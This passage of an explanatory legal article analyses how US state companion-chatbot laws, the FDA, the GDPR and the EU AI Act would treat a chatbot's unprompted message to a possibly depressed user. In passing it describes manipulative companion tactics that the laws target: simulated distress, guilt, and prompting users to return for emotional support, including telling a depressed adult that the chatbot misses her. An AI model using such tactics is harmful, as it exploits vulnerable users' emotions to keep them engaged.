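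New York's law requires operators to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, refer users to crisis services and regularly remind them that they aren't talking to a human, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). The law's definition of an AI companion also includes asking unprompted questions about emotions, so such questions help to bring an app under the law, but they aren't forbidden. Connecticut has required reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts since October 2026, according to Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations*.

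Washington's law comes closest to regulating the first message. Washington and Oregon both passed laws on companion chatbots in March 2026, which take effect on 1 January 2027. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) describes them as a new generation of rules that also covers how chatbots keep people engaged. Washington's law requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent manipulative techniques that create or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. The bill text from the Washington State Legislature lists "reminding or prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship" as one of these techniques. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* lists the same restriction in the enacted law, along with restrictions on simulated distress, loneliness and guilt.

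This restriction applies only if the operator knows the user is a minor or directs the chatbot at minors. Oregon's protections also apply when an operator has reason to believe that a user is a minor (Morgan Lewis, *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions*, 2026). A company there therefore has less reason to avoid asking users their age. Oregon also bars a chatbot from simulating emotional distress when a minor wants to end the conversation.

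The table gives a likely reading of how these laws would treat Mia's message. No court has ruled on a message like it.

| State | In force from | If Dana is 30 | If the app knows Dana is 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 5 November 2025 | Allowed, but the app must tell her that Mia isn't human | Same |
| California | 1 January 2026 | Allowed, but she should have received a crisis referral on Sunday if her remark expressed suicidal thoughts | Same, with extra reminders that Mia is AI |
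| Washington | 1 January 2027 | Allowed, but the app must tell her that Mia is AI | Probably prohibited, because it prompts her to return for emotional support |
| Oregon | 1 January 2027 | Probably allowed | Depends on whether she had said she wanted to leave, and whether "worried sick" counts as a claim to have feelings |

Washington's rule is sensible for Mia's message, but it could discourage better ones. If an app asked a 15-year-old whether they were safe and invited a reply, a cautious lawyer might treat the message as a prompt to return for emotional support. The app could reduce the legal risk by giving the teenager a crisis line and encouraging them to talk to a trusted adult, without inviting them back, but some teenagers who would have replied to the app would not contact either.

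Adults get much less protection from these laws. The companion laws would probably allow a company to tell a depressed 30-year-old every week that her chatbot misses her, as long as the company disclosed that the chatbot was AI and had a protocol for suicidal users.

### When a chatbot offers therapy

Other rules depend on whether a company claims to provide treatment. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, passed in 2025, bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Those professionals may not let AI detect clients' emotions or mental states, or communicate therapeutically with clients on its own. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

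Mia's message doesn't offer therapy, so the Illinois law probably wouldn't apply to it. It could apply if Mia offered to treat Dana's depression with a course of cognitive behavioural therapy. The law may therefore restrict a clinic that wants software to flag patients and start therapeutic conversations more than a companion app that does something similar but describes it as friendship, even though the clinic is the one with staff who could take over from the software.

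Since July 2026, Tennessee has barred AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals, according to Orrick. Mia doesn't claim to be one. Rottenberg's chatbot came closer when it introduced itself as "Harry, your personal therapist", but it did so because of a prompt she had given it, and it didn't mention a licence.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also looks at what a product is meant to do. Software intended to diagnose or treat depression can count as a medical device, but an app that only promises companionship usually doesn't. In November 2025, the agency's Digital Health Advisory Committee held a public meeting on mental health devices that use generative AI, none of which the FDA had authorised at the time. The committee only gives advice, so the meeting created no new duties for companies. The FDA could more easily treat Mia as a device if her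 makers advertised that she could detect depression and relieve it with timely messages than if the same software did these things without being advertised that way.

### European rules on the flag itself

European law restricts flagging a user as possibly depressed more than it restricts messaging them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits companies from processing data about someone's health, including mental health, unless an exception applies. A conclusion that Dana may be depressed, drawn from her chats, would very probably count as health data even though she never mentioned a diagnosis. It would count even if it were wrong, because the EU's Court of Justice held in a 2023 case involving Meta that the prohibition on processing sensitive data applies whether or not the information revealed is correct.

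The most realistic exception for a companion app is explicit consent. Dana would have to agree specifically to the app looking for signs of depression, and accepting its general terms wouldn't be enough. The exception for protecting someone's life, which Samaritans invoked for Radar under the earlier law, would hardly cover a user who is typing, because for health data it applies only to people who are physically or legally unable to consent. Another exception covers information that people have clearly made public themselves, so it doesn't apply to a private chat.

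The EU's AI Act requires companies to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, so a chatbot's first message would need a label unless this was already obvious. The Act also prohibits AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation in ways likely to cause significant harm. A regulator might argue that severe depression is a disability, but it would be hard to prove that one message was likely to cause such harm. The Act's rules on emotion recognition cover systems that use biometric data such as faces and voices, so they wouldn't apply to software that only reads what a user types.

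The data protection rules carry much larger penalties than China's measures: fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. They would also apply earlier, because the app would need Dana's explicit consent before its software analysed Sunday's conversation for signs of depression. It could ask for this when she signed up. If Dana refused, Mia could arguably still respond to what she had just written and give her a crisis number, but the app couldn't save a depression score and use it on Friday to decide whether to write to her.
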